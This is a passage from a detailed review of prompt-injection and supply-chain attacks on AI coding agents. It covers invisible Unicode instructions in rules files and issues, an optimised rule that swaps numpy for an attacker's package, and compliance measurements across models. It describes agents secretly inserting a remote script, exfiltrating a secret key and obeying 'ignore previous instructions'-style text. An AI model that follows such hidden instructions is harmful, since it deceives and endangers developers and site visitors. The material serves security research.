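| GPT-5-Mini | 64% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64% | 66% |

The tests passed patches with and without the weakness at almost the same rate. The chance that a GPT-5-Mini patch contained the weakness was 81.7% before testing and 82.7% among patches that passed. The tests showed whether the agent had fixed the bug, but a maintainer could not take a pass as evidence that the patch was safe.

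Static analysers can also understate how often an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues included Bandit's warnings in their definition of success, so SWExploit's success rates exclude any weakness that Bandit missed. Trad and colleagues used their own checks instead to judge the patches written in response to SWEADV's bug reports, and Bandit flagged only 10.4% to 13.2% of the patches in which the attack had succeeded.

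### Vulnerable patches when nobody attacks

Agents sometimes write vulnerable patches even from unaltered bug reports. Peng and colleagues examined correct SWE-bench patches from mini-SWE-agent and found security weaknesses in 6.0% of those by Qwen3-Coder, 5.0% by Kimi-K2-Instruct, 4.5% by GPT-5 mini and 4.3% by Claude Sonnet 4. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) also found a few cases of command injection and similar weaknesses in SWE-bench patches from each of four repair agents. The human developers' patches contained some of the same types of weakness, though in different places.

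*Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) reports no vulnerabilities in any agent's patches. But it also found none in the files before the agents changed them, or in the human developers' fixes, so the code may have been clean or the scanner may have missed vulnerabilities.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues' *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed account of such cases. They define a silent failure as a patch that passes the available functional checks but contains a security weakness. They gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable results. Of the patches that passed the functional checks, automated checks flagged 252 as suspect, and a manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, or 16.5% of all results.

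The researchers chose tasks where security mattered, and in later rounds looked for particular kinds of failure. Many tasks began with vulnerable code that the agent was supposed to make safe. The rate therefore shouldn't be expected in everyday bug fixing. In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In one of these, it added a length check and renamed some variables around an unsafe system command, but kept the command. In another 36 cases, it added a protection that an attacker could get around.

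The remaining 52 cases are the closest match to an attack, because the agent introduced a weakness that the original code didn't have. They make up 5.0% of all results, close to Peng and colleagues' 4.3% to 6.0%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the models, tasks and denominators differ. Most of the weaknesses were fairly mild. Bai and colleagues rated 46 of the 52 as medium severity, and many were in configuration files rather than the main program.

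An accidental weakness rate of around 5% has little effect on the SWExploit and SWEADV results, because their checks look for a particular function in a particular place.

Some of the frameworks in Bai and colleagues' study included a second agent to review the first one's work, but it rarely caught the problem. Different frameworks also tended to produce the same type of weakness. At least three did so on 26 of the tasks, which account for 107 of the 170 cases. Since every framework ran GPT-4o-mini, the cause may be the model or the tasks rather than anything common to repair agents. If such mistakes are predictable in newer models too, an attacker might be able to find a genuine bug that agents tend to fix insecurely and report it honestly, without needing a false traceback or a hidden requirement.

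## A rules file with invisible instructions

In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor, which hides malicious instructions in a rules file, a kind of instruction file that developers often copy from strangers. A maintainer might notice the odd request in a malicious bug report, but a developer who reads the rules file can't see these instructions because they consist of characters that a screen doesn't show.

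### A simple web page with an extra script

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes how the attack worked in Cursor:

1. The researchers wrote a rules file that looked like ordinary advice on HTML, the language of web pages.
2. They added more instructions to the file in invisible characters.
3. They asked Cursor's agent for a simple page made only of HTML.
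4. Cursor wrote the page and included a script from a site that the attacker controlled. Its reply didn't mention the script.

According to the security news site SC Media, the hidden text contained instructions to add the script to the end of every file and not to mention the change to the developer. It also included the false explanation that the script was necessary to secure the project and was part of company policy.

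A web page needs only one line to load an outside script:

```html
<script src="https://attacker.example/a.js"></script>
```

Every visitor's browser downloads whatever that address holds at the time and runs it as part of the page. An attacker could serve a harmless script while the developer tests the page, then replace it with one that copies passwords as visitors type them, without changing how the page looks.

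Karliner reports that GitHub Copilot added the script too. He lists other possible uses of hidden rules, such as getting an assistant to write weak encryption or login checks that can be bypassed, but he describes demonstrations only of the script. The post gives no success rate, number of attempts or model version, so it shows only that the attack worked at least once in each product. Pillar promotes its own scanner for rules files in the post, so it had an interest in presenting a striking example. The researchers don't report testing the same instructions in plain text, so the demonstration can't show whether hiding the instructions made the assistants more or less likely to follow them.

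The attacker still has to get the file into a project. Karliner suggests this could happen through developer forums, starter templates or pull requests, and he found that GitHub's page for reviewing pull requests didn't display the hidden characters either. Once a project accepts the file, the file can affect every team member's sessions, and anyone who copies the project also copies the file.

The script line, however, is visible in the finished page. A developer who reads the code would probably notice it in a 12-line page, but would be less likely to notice it in a 700-line change.

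### The replies from Cursor and GitHub

Pillar reported the attack to both companies before publishing it:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Pillar reported the attack to Cursor |
| 27 February | Cursor replied that it was investigating |
| 6 March | Cursor concluded that the risk was the users' responsibility |
| 7 March | Pillar sent more detail and a further demonstration |
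| 8 March | Cursor repeated that this was not a vulnerability on its side |
| 12 March | Pillar reported the attack to GitHub, which replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions |
| 18 March | Pillar published its post |

The companies' position is easier to defend for the generated page than for the rules file. A developer can review the page and reject a script they didn't ask for, but they can't review an instruction that neither their editor nor GitHub's website displays. GitHub partly accepted this point on 1 May, when its website began to show a warning on files that contain hidden text (GitHub, 2025).

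### Characters that display as nothing

Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, gives every character a number called a code point. Some characters are invisible because their purpose is to change how neighbouring characters look or behave. A person reading the text can't see these characters, but their code points are still converted into the tokens that a language model receives.

Four families of characters matter here, and all of them have legitimate uses:

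| Family | Ordinary use | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Mark where a long word may break, control whether letters join in Persian and Arabic, and combine emoji | Two different ones can stand for 0 and 1 |
| Tag characters | Identify the region in some flag emoji, such as Scotland's | Each is an invisible counterpart of a letter, digit or punctuation mark |
| Variation selectors | Choose the version of the character before them, such as a plain or a coloured check mark | There are 256, one for every value of a byte |
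| Bidirectional controls | Set the order of text that mixes languages such as English and Arabic | They can display text in a different order from the one in the file |

The tag characters duplicate the printable part of ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), virtually no font displays them. That paper proposes a benign use, in which a teacher hides tag text in an assignment to detect students who paste it into a chatbot.

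Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of Unicode's control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It kept 130 that left no visible trace in any of the three, but warned that some browsers and editors might show them as a symbol or a gap.

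Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested two ways of writing a hidden message. For example, the letter R has the code point 82, which is 01010010 in binary. The zero-width encoding uses a zero-width space for each 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for each 1, so R becomes eight invisible characters. The tag encoding adds a fixed amount to the code point, so R becomes a single invisible character.

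For a phrase of 12 characters, the sizes are:

- **Zero-width encoding:** 12 × 8 = 96 characters, or 288 bytes in UTF-8, the usual format for text files
- **Tag encoding:** 12 × 1 = 12 characters, or 48 bytes

A 300-character instruction would take about 7 KB in the first encoding and 1.2 KB in the second. Either would fit within Codex's default limit of 32 KiB.

The two encodings probably also take different skills to read. To read tag text, a model only has to learn which letter each tag stands for. To read the zero-width version, it has to split a long sequence of two characters into groups of eight and convert each group from binary. A model would find this hard to do without a program, though a short one could do it easily.

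Hidden text survives copying and pasting, and Karliner's post contains an example. In its reference list, the title of one linked article ends with tag characters that spell out a request to print 20 emoji and a joke about getting hacked. The article is about hiding text this way, so somebody may well have copied the characters along with the title.

### Trojan Source, a trick on human readers

Attackers could deceive programmers with such characters before language models wrote much code. In *Trojan Source*, which Graves cites as a forerunner, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson used bidirectional control characters to hide vulnerabilities in source code.

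A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, reads characters in the order the file stores them, while an editor displays them in the order the controls specify. An attacker can use this difference to make part of a comment look like code. For example, a reviewer might see a line that checks whether a user is an administrator before deleting a file. In the stored order, the check is inside a comment, so the compiler ignores it and anyone can delete the file.

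Trojan Source hides the vulnerability itself, because the code a reviewer sees differs from the flawed code the computer runs. Pillar's Rules File Backdoor doesn't hide the vulnerability. The computer never runs the rules file, and the flaw appears only when a model writes it into another file as visible text. But a Trojan Source file contains one flaw that the attacker had to write by hand, while a single rules file can affect any number of new programs.

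### Reverse CAPTCHA: how readily models obey hidden text

Karliner writes that AI models can fully read invisible text. Graves tested this claim with 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. CAPTCHAs are the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and the test is called Reverse CAPTCHA because the model can read something that a person can't.

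Graves placed the hidden text between the first and second words of the question. A model complied if its reply contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. For both encodings, he tried four versions of the prompt:

- no hint that the question contained hidden text
- a statement in the system prompt that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction
- full decoding rules in the system prompt
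- full decoding rules, with the hidden text reworded as a typical injection that begins by dismissing all earlier instructions

He ran each version with and without a tool that let the model write and run Python code. With control questions that had no hidden text, this produced 8,308 outputs from five models. The table shows how often the models complied, averaged over both encodings and all four versions:

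| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool made a large difference because it let models decode the invisible characters by writing code. When models complied with the hidden instructions, they had usually written a few lines of Python to convert the characters back to letters.

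The averages in the right-hand column are a misleading guide to real attacks, though, because three of the four versions included a hint. Without a hint, the models complied at most 1.1% of the time when they had no code tool, and between 0% and 11% of the time when they had one. Graves treats the results with hints as a measure of whether a model can decode hidden text when prompted to. The results without hints are better evidence of what happens when a model comes across such text, and they don't support the claim that models read it readily.

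#### Differences between OpenAI and Anthropic models

With the code tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed zero-width text 69% to 70% of the time but almost never followed tag text. Claude Opus 4 followed tag text every time and zero-width text 48% to 68% of the time. Graves concludes that OpenAI's models are more susceptible to the zero-width encoding and Anthropic's to tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception, following zero-width text 27.5% of the time and tag text 22.5% of the time across all conditions.

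Graves suggests that the companies' tokenisers treat the characters differently. *Amp Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, supports a simpler explanation, that OpenAI removes tag characters before its models read them. That would explain why GPT-5.2 failed on tag text even when it had the decoding rules and a tool to apply them.

#### The effect of typical injection wording

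Wording the hidden text as a typical injection lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Graves thinks the commanding tone may have strengthened Sonnet 4's tendency to follow instructions.

However, the comparison is unfair because the injection wording always came with full decoding rules, while the figures for the plain wording appear to include cases without a hint. Without those cases, and assuming similar numbers of trials for each version, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with the plain wording roughly 63% to 66% of the time, so the apparent increase disappears. The same correction makes the drop larger for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, which fits Graves's view that training has taught them to resist this sort of language.

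#### From trivia to coding

Reverse CAPTCHA contains no coding tasks, so it isn't clear whether models would follow hidden instructions more or less often in a real project. An instruction to load a stranger's script may trigger a model's safety training, whereas a wrong trivia answer is harmless and gives it little reason to refuse. But a coding agent normally has a tool for running code, and a model may be more willing to act on hidden text in a rules file, which is supposed to contain instructions, than in a trivia question.

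An attacker who writes a rules file can also put a hint in its visible text. But a hint as explicit as those in the experiment would give the attack away, because few legitimate rules files explain how to decode invisible characters.

### Variation selectors that don't spell anything

Invisible characters can also influence a model without encoding any words. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) added hundreds of variation selectors to the end of a prompt. A search program changed ten of them at a time and kept a change if it made the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen word, such as "Sure". The method resembles the search behind INSEC's strange comments, but it needs the model's token probabilities.

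On 50 harmful questions, the optimised selectors got four older open-weight models to answer between 80% and 100% of the time. The researchers then tried prompt injection. Each of 50 prompts asked the model to judge the sentiment of a text, and was followed by an injected instruction to ignore that task and say whether a message was spam. The table shows how often the models did the spam task:

| Model | No selectors | Random selectors | Optimised selectors |
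|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 12% | 38% | 100% |

The injected instruction was in plain text, so a reader would have seen it. The selectors only made the models more likely to follow it. The test was also easy, because the search directly raised the probability of the word "Spam", a valid answer to the injected task. A model pushed into writing that word would appear to have switched tasks.

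For a rules file, the attacker would have to find selectors that work with coding requests they haven't seen. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 search steps for a prompt they already had, and did not test code or a commercial model.

### Hidden text in real coding agents

The tests closest to Pillar's are on Rehberger's blog. He used tag characters in each, and most date from the summer of 2025.

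Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* is the most relevant example because the hidden text changed the code that the agent wrote. Jules is Google's coding agent, which runs on Gemini models. Rehberger filed a GitHub issue that visibly asked for a comment in a program's main function. He also hid instructions in the issue, written in tag characters, that told Jules to add a function that prints a message and to compile and test the result. Jules added the function and ran the program.

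The function was harmless, but whoever wrote the hidden instruction could have requested harmful code instead. Rehberger notes that Jules didn't pick up hidden text every time. Jules also listed the extra function in the plan it showed before starting work, so the user had a chance to notice it, but Jules approved the plan automatically unless the user stepped in.

In other tools, the hidden text led to actions on the developer's machine or on the web:

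- In Windsurf, an apparently empty file made Claude Sonnet 3.7 use a web tool. Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to detect the characters but didn't act on them, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*.
- In Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, hidden text led the agent to look up a secret key and send it to an outside address. Sourcegraph fixed the problem soon after Rehberger reported it in June 2025.
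- Amazon Q Developer, which used Claude models, followed hidden text in a file. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* adds that the attack was less reliable than one in ordinary text, because the latest Claude models sometimes refused. Amazon reported a fix on 8 August 2025.

In the Amp and Amazon Q tests, Rehberger found that the attack was more reliable when a few visible words before the hidden text told the model to act on what followed. Hints were also important in Reverse CAPTCHA. Rehberger's tests show that a hint can be short enough to pass for part of an ordinary document.

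The most recent test, from February 2026, used a skill, which is a file much like a rules file. For Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger added hidden text to the instructions of a skill about security best practices that OpenAI had published. When he used the skill in Claude Code, which he had allowed to run commands without asking, the agent downloaded a script from the internet and ran it. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

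When he repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused to follow it. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made this change on purpose. The claude.ai chatbot, tested the day before his post, had no such protection for skills.

#### Why the demonstrations and the measurements differ

Rehberger got hidden text to work in several agents, while Graves found that models given no hint complied at most 11% of the time. The results differ partly because a demonstration needs only one success, and Rehberger doesn't report how many attempts each one took. He also adjusted his wording until it worked, whereas Graves used fixed phrases.

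A low success rate may still be enough for an attacker who hides text in a rules file, because the agent reloads the file in every session. If the hidden text worked in 5% of sessions, independently, the chance of at least one success in 20 sessions would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But each failed attempt risks exposing the attack, since an agent that detects the text may report it to the developer, as Claude Code did.

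Results also depend on the program around the model, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that a researcher tested chatbots and found Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable to hidden tag text, while Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot filtered their input and were safe. However, Claude models followed such text in Windsurf and Amazon Q.

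FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, describes a related test that hid instructions behind an emoji. The hidden instructions worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Meta's chatbot.

None of these tests shows how often the attack corrupts code. A controlled test would run a set of ordinary programming tasks with the rule in plain text, with the same rule in tag characters, and with no rule, then count the programs that both work and contain the flaw.

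### How often hidden text turns up

Demonstrations were far more common than attacks in the one large survey of GitHub. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for text that GitHub doesn't display in the READMEs of the two million projects with the most stars in June 2026. They found invisible Unicode characters in 1,777 of the READMEs, or 0.09%.

The researchers decoded every case by hand. Nearly all were either legitimate, such as emoji, flags and Persian or Arabic spelling, or leftovers from copying and pasting. Others were examples in projects about security testing, or copies of one well-known jailbreak. Only one README contained an invisible instruction to agents reading it. They were to praise every contribution by a named person, address the project's owner by an honorific title, and keep the request secret.

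Most people who hide text from readers use a simpler method, the HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out when it displays a page. Of the 107 projects whose READMEs contained hidden text for AI agents, 105 used HTML comments. These comments need no special characters and are common in legitimate files, so they attract little attention. But developers often open rules files in an editor, where HTML comments are visible and tag characters usually are not.

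The survey doesn't show how common Pillar's attack is, because it covered READMEs, not rules files. Nakibly and Babo also examined about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, but searched them only for HTML comments, so they would have missed an issue like the one Rehberger wrote for Jules. Rehberger scanned two collections of skills and found emoji and a few test cases for scanners, but no hidden instructions.

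Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, report that senders of fraudulent emails also use these characters to disguise words from email filters.

### What invisibility adds to the attack

A malicious rules file can work without hidden text, which helps the attacker only if someone would otherwise read the file and object. Liu and colleagues' command-hijacking attacks used readable payloads and succeeded in most of their tests on Cursor. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker can add a harmful prompt to a useful rules file and upload it for others to download.

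*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) isolates what tag characters contribute to such an attack. The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. A person approves each connection after seeing a description of the tools, and the agent then passes the description to the model. Rashidi tried eight ways of planting instructions through this channel. All eight delivered the instructions to the model, but only tag characters also kept them off the approval screen. He didn't test whether a model would obey the instructions.

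Hiding the instructions therefore helps an attacker get past human reviewers but may make the model less likely to follow them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of developers install a rules file without reading it, and that the others would spot a visible malicious rule. If models follow the visible rule 80% of the time and the invisible one 20% of the time, the visible version succeeds with 64% of developers, while the invisible version succeeds with 20% even though all of them install it. An attacker who relies on developers not reading the file would then do better with visible text.

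Hidden text is most useful to an attacker when one careful reader controls what reaches everyone else. The maintainer of a popular collection of rules might reject a file with a visible malicious rule before it reached anyone, but a file with invisible text could pass the same review and reach every user of the collection. Pillar's finding that GitHub's review page didn't show the characters is therefore probably the most important part of its report.

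Hiding the text also lets the attacker be blunt and use whatever wording works best on the model. A visible rule would have to sound reasonable, for example by presenting the script as the company's usual tool for counting visitors, and a visible instruction to keep the change secret from the developer would be hard to explain. Hiding the text helps less when the goal is subtler. A rule that recommends an outdated encryption method can be left visible, because many reviewers wouldn't recognise it as bad advice.

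Hidden text makes the cause of the attack harder to find. A developer who discovers the strange script might search the project for the address it came from. The search would find the generated page but not the rules file, because the address is written there in different code points. The developer might then delete the script and find it again in the next page the agent writes.

The same property makes the attack easier for a program to detect than a malicious rule in plain English, which has no comparable mark. Flag emoji contain only short runs of tag characters, so a run of several hundred has almost no innocent explanation. The scanner that Rehberger published with *Scary Agent Skills* raises an alarm at more than ten in a row.

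## Rules files that swap one software package for another

A malicious rule can be readable and still escape notice if it looks like ordinary project policy. Most programs depend on packages, which are ready-made software that developers download from a public registry, and rules files often specify which packages an agent should use. In the package hallucination attack, which Wang and colleagues described in October 2026, the attacker edits a shared rules file, adding a readable rule to use the attacker's package instead of a well-known one.

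In Python, the corrupted code differs from honest code by a few characters:

```python
import numpy as np       # the real package
import numpy_hl as np    # the attacker's package
```

Numpy is a standard library for numerical work. The attacker's copy offers the same functions under the same names, so the rest of the program works as before. It also contains hidden code, which runs when the program uses the package and could steal data or alter a database. The attacker has to upload both the rules file and the package, but the developer only has to adopt the rules file, because somebody will install the package later when they install what the code imports.

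ImportSnare's poisoned documents have the same goal, but they affect a request only if a retriever selects one of them, whereas an agent loads its rules file in every session. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had already published essentially the same attack in May, under the name Dependency Steering, in *Trust Me, Import This*, although Wang and colleagues call the threat previously unexplored.

### Accidental imports of packages that don't exist

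Even without an attacker, a model sometimes invents a plausible package name and writes code that imports it. This mistake is called a hallucination. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers such a name, uploads malware under it and waits for someone to install it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages it mentioned didn't exist, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 4.1%. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

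These rates count all the invented names, but an attacker benefits only from the ones they have registered. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 605 invented names a total of 1,098 times, so the average name came up less than twice in 40,000 answers. Even the 104 names that all five models invented averaged 26 mentions each in almost 200,000 answers. When Churilov checked about six months later, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that didn't exist when a model invented them, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

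In the package hallucination attack, the model follows an instruction rather than hallucinating. The attacker chooses the package name in advance, and the rule can affect every task that calls for numpy. But the attack reaches only people who use the rules file, whereas slopsquatting can reach anyone who uses the model.

### How PackHallu writes the rule

A plain request to use a different package rarely works. When Wang and colleagues repeated a one-sentence request several times in a rules file, the agents imported the attacker's package in only about 14% of cases on average. The researchers therefore built PackHallu, a program that searches for more persuasive wording.

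The attacker doesn't know which agent or model the victim will use, or what the victim will ask for. They work on their own machine with a surrogate agent and a set of practice tasks. To save time, the surrogate isn't a full coding agent. It is a language model that acts out a whole coding session in a single response. The same model also rewrites the rule:

1. **Starting rule.** The attacker writes one sentence asking for their package wherever the real one would appear.
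2. **Self-critique.** The model reads the rule and writes down what is most likely to make it fail. Since the model also plays the agent, it is in effect predicting its own response.
3. **Strategy.** The model proposes a way to correct that weakness. It sees a few sample strategies but may invent others.
4. **Rewriting.** The model writes three new versions of the rule.
5. **Scoring.** The program puts each version into a rules file, and the surrogate works through ten practice tasks with it.
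6. **Selection.** The five versions with the highest scores go through steps 2 to 5 again. After 20 rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring version from any round.

With these settings, the program tries 282 versions and simulates 2,820 coding sessions. A full search took 24 to 30 hours on one or two graphics cards, so an individual attacker could run one.

The score of a rule p is the share of practice tasks on which the attacker's package comes up often enough:

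score(p) = (1/T) × Σ 1[n(p, q) ≥ τ]

Here T is the number of tasks, q is one of them, and n(p, q) is how many times the package's name appears in the surrogate's working record for that task. The bracket equals 1 if the name appears at least τ times and 0 otherwise.

The working record, or trajectory, includes the surrogate's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final code. Suppose the surrogate considers `numpy_hl` at length but then imports numpy. A check of the final code alone would give that rule a zero, the same as a rule the surrogate had ignored. Scoring the whole record gives the rule partial credit, so the search can build on it. However, a rule can earn the same credit when the surrogate names the package only to warn against it.

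The researchers tested the design by removing one part at a time, apparently in a test on pandas, a data-analysis package. The full method got the attacker's package into 83.9% of programs. The rate fell to 57.0% when scoring covered only the final code, to 62.4% without the critique and to 63.4% without the strategy. With one practice task per version instead of ten, it fell to 21.5%. A single task can only give a score of 0% or 100%, which makes it hard to tell a good rule from a lucky one.

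#### What the finished rules look like

The published examples are emphatic orders, with much of the text in capital letters. They present the swap as a mandatory migration with no exceptions. One adds that the project will reject code containing the old package, and another states that it takes priority over all other instructions.

One of these rules was 139 tokens long, or 1% of the roughly 13,800 tokens the model received for a task. Wang and colleagues think such rules work because they attract more of the model's attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the others. In one test, their rule received 0.68% of the attention, compared with 0.24% to 0.33% for rules written by other methods. But this percentage adds up the attention paid to every token in the rule, so longer rules tend to score higher. The repeated one-sentence request, as published, is only about a third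 as long as theirs.

The researchers also say the attacker aims for stealth, which they define as writing the rule in meaningful text rather than a string of odd tokens. But the score doesn't account for how noticeable the rule is, and by default the rule goes at the top of the file, where a developer who read the file would almost certainly notice it. The developer might still accept it, since companies do replace public packages with their own versions.

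### Importing the package and running it

An import harms nobody until the program runs. Wang and colleagues therefore report two rates:

- **Syntactic attack success rate (SASR)** starts from the tasks in which the agent imports the real package when there is no attack. It is the share of those tasks in which the agent imports the attacker's package under attack.
- **Deployable attack success rate (DASR)** starts from the tasks in which the agent imports the real package and the code also runs when there is no attack. It is the share of those tasks in which the code written under attack runs and sets off the hidden code.

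For example, an agent might be given 100 numpy tasks. Without an attack, it imports numpy in 80 of them, and the program runs in 60 of those 80. Under attack, it imports `numpy_hl` in 64 of the 80, an SASR of 80%. The hidden code runs in 39 of the 60, a DASR of 65%.

DASR is the better guide to corrupted code, though it doesn't require the program to give the right answer.

The researchers made working copies of ten packages and hosted them on a local registry. Each copy printed a message in place of real malware. The main test covered pandas, numpy, matplotlib, scipy and seaborn, using tasks from BigCodeBench in which the agent writes a program from scratch. The researchers optimised one rule per model on numpy tasks kept out of the test, then changed the package names in the rule for the other four packages.

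All the agents in this test ran on OpenHands, an open-source agent program. The table shows results averaged over the five packages. TAP, the strongest of the five rival methods, is a search originally built for jailbreaks.

| Model | TAP, SASR | PackHallu, SASR | PackHallu, DASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33% | 58% | 28% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 48% | 68% | 63% |
| GLM4.7-Flash-30B | 76% | 84% | 75% |
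| Gemma4-31B | 33% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 35% | 94% | 86% |
| **Average** | **44.9%** | **79.29%** | **67.68%** |

Wang and colleagues report that PackHallu's SASR is 5.29 times that of the Combined Attack, which averaged 15.0%. The Combined Attack is a fixed text that says the task is complete and tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. PackHallu's SASR is only about 1.8 times TAP's, and its DASR is about twice TAP's.

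PackHallu did not always have the highest DASR. With GLM4.7-Flash-30B, TAP scored higher on both pandas (86.6% against 73.2%) and numpy (65.3% against 59.7%). Two other attacks could use the victim model's internal parameters but did far worse than both PackHallu and TAP, evidently because the strings of odd tokens they produced don't work well as project policy.

Numpy was the hardest package to replace, even though the researchers had optimised the rules on it. Attacks tended to succeed less often on packages with more downloads. The researchers suggest this is because the models' training data contains so many correct uses of popular packages that the models' choice is harder to change. That is plausible, but five packages are too few to establish it.

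### Other models, agents and tasks

In the main test, the attacker's surrogate used the same model as the victim's agent, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. The researchers therefore took the rule they had optimised on Qwen3-Coder-30B and tried it on 11 other models, still in OpenHands:

| Victim's model | SASR, average of five packages | SASR, numpy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35% | 46% |
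| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 58% | 25% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 39% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 79% | 25% |
| Gemma4-31B | 87% | 75% |
| GLM4.7-Flash-30B | 88% | 67% |
| Hy3-Preview | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Instruct-235B | 96% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 95% |

The average is 78%, almost the same as in the main test. This slightly overstates the attack's effectiveness, because most of the added models are larger and happened to be more susceptible. For the four models that appear in both tables, the average fell from 76% with a rule optimised on the model itself to 67% with one optimised on a different model. An attacker who guesses the victim's model wrong is therefore only somewhat less successful.

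The numpy column calls for more caution because the paper gives conflicting figures for what it describes as the same setting. The reference result, in which Qwen3-Coder-30B is attacked with its own rule, has an SASR of 24.68% for numpy in this table but 81.82% in two others. The figures for the other four packages are identical in all three tables. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the lower figure is correct, the headline average drops only from 79.3% to 77.0%. But if the numpy column comes from a different rule or a faulty run, several models may be more susceptible on numpy than the table suggests.

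Changing the agent program made about as little difference as changing the model. With Qwen3-Coder-30B in five other open-source programs, SASR ranged from 60% in OpenCode to 96% in Pi Coding Agent. The individual results average 75.5%, although the researchers report an average of 71.55%.

The hardest test changed both the program and the model:

| Victim's agent | Model | SASR, lowest to highest package | SASR, average | DASR, average |
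|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 81% to 96% | 88% | 87% |
| Cursor | Automatic choice | 69% to 98% | 84% | 83% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75% to 94% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% to 59% | 44% | 43% |

The two rates differ widely for OpenCode because many of the corrupted programs it wrote never triggered the hidden code. In Cursor and Claude Code, nearly every program that imported the attacker's package also ran.

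#### The fall on existing projects

The attack was much weaker when agents had to change an existing project. In RefactorBench tasks, an agent reorganises code across several files of a real open-source project. SASR there was 18.60% (8 of 43 tasks) and DASR was 16.28% (7 of 43). With so few tasks, the true SASR could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. On DS-1000, a collection of data-science questions that the agent answers with new code, SASR was 53.33%.

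Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to dilution, since the rule takes up less of the context when the agent has read a lot of project code. Results from Liu, Hsu and colleagues fit this explanation. When they gave models a programming question and a rules file, without a full agent's instructions and tool descriptions, a plain recommendation of the attacker's package succeeded up to 87.5% of the time. Lengthening the file generally weakened even their optimised attack.

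Factors other than dilution by the longer context could also explain the lower rate. In an existing project, the files already import the real package, and an agent asked to reorganise them has little reason to replace a working import. The RefactorBench tasks also involved different packages, such as twisted and urllib3. The study doesn't separate these effects from dilution. Much professional work consists of changes to existing code, so the 18.60% is probably a better guide to that setting than the 79.29%.

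### Whether more capable models are more susceptible

Wang and colleagues conclude that, within one agent program, more capable models were more susceptible. They measured capability as the share of tasks the agent solved without an attack. They attribute the result to stronger models following instructions more faithfully, including bad ones. SWEADV suggests the same about malicious bug reports.

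Stronger models did not always have a higher SASR in the transfer test. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had the lowest, and several much larger models were near the top. But GPT-5.5, surely one of the strongest models in the study, averaged 76%, below Gemma4-31B and GLM4.7-Flash-30B, which are small enough to run on the researchers' own graphics cards. The borrowed rule also suits some models poorly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's SASR was 58% with a rule optimised on it and 35% with the one optimised on Qwen3-Coder-30B, so part of its apparent resistance comes from the poor match between rule and model.

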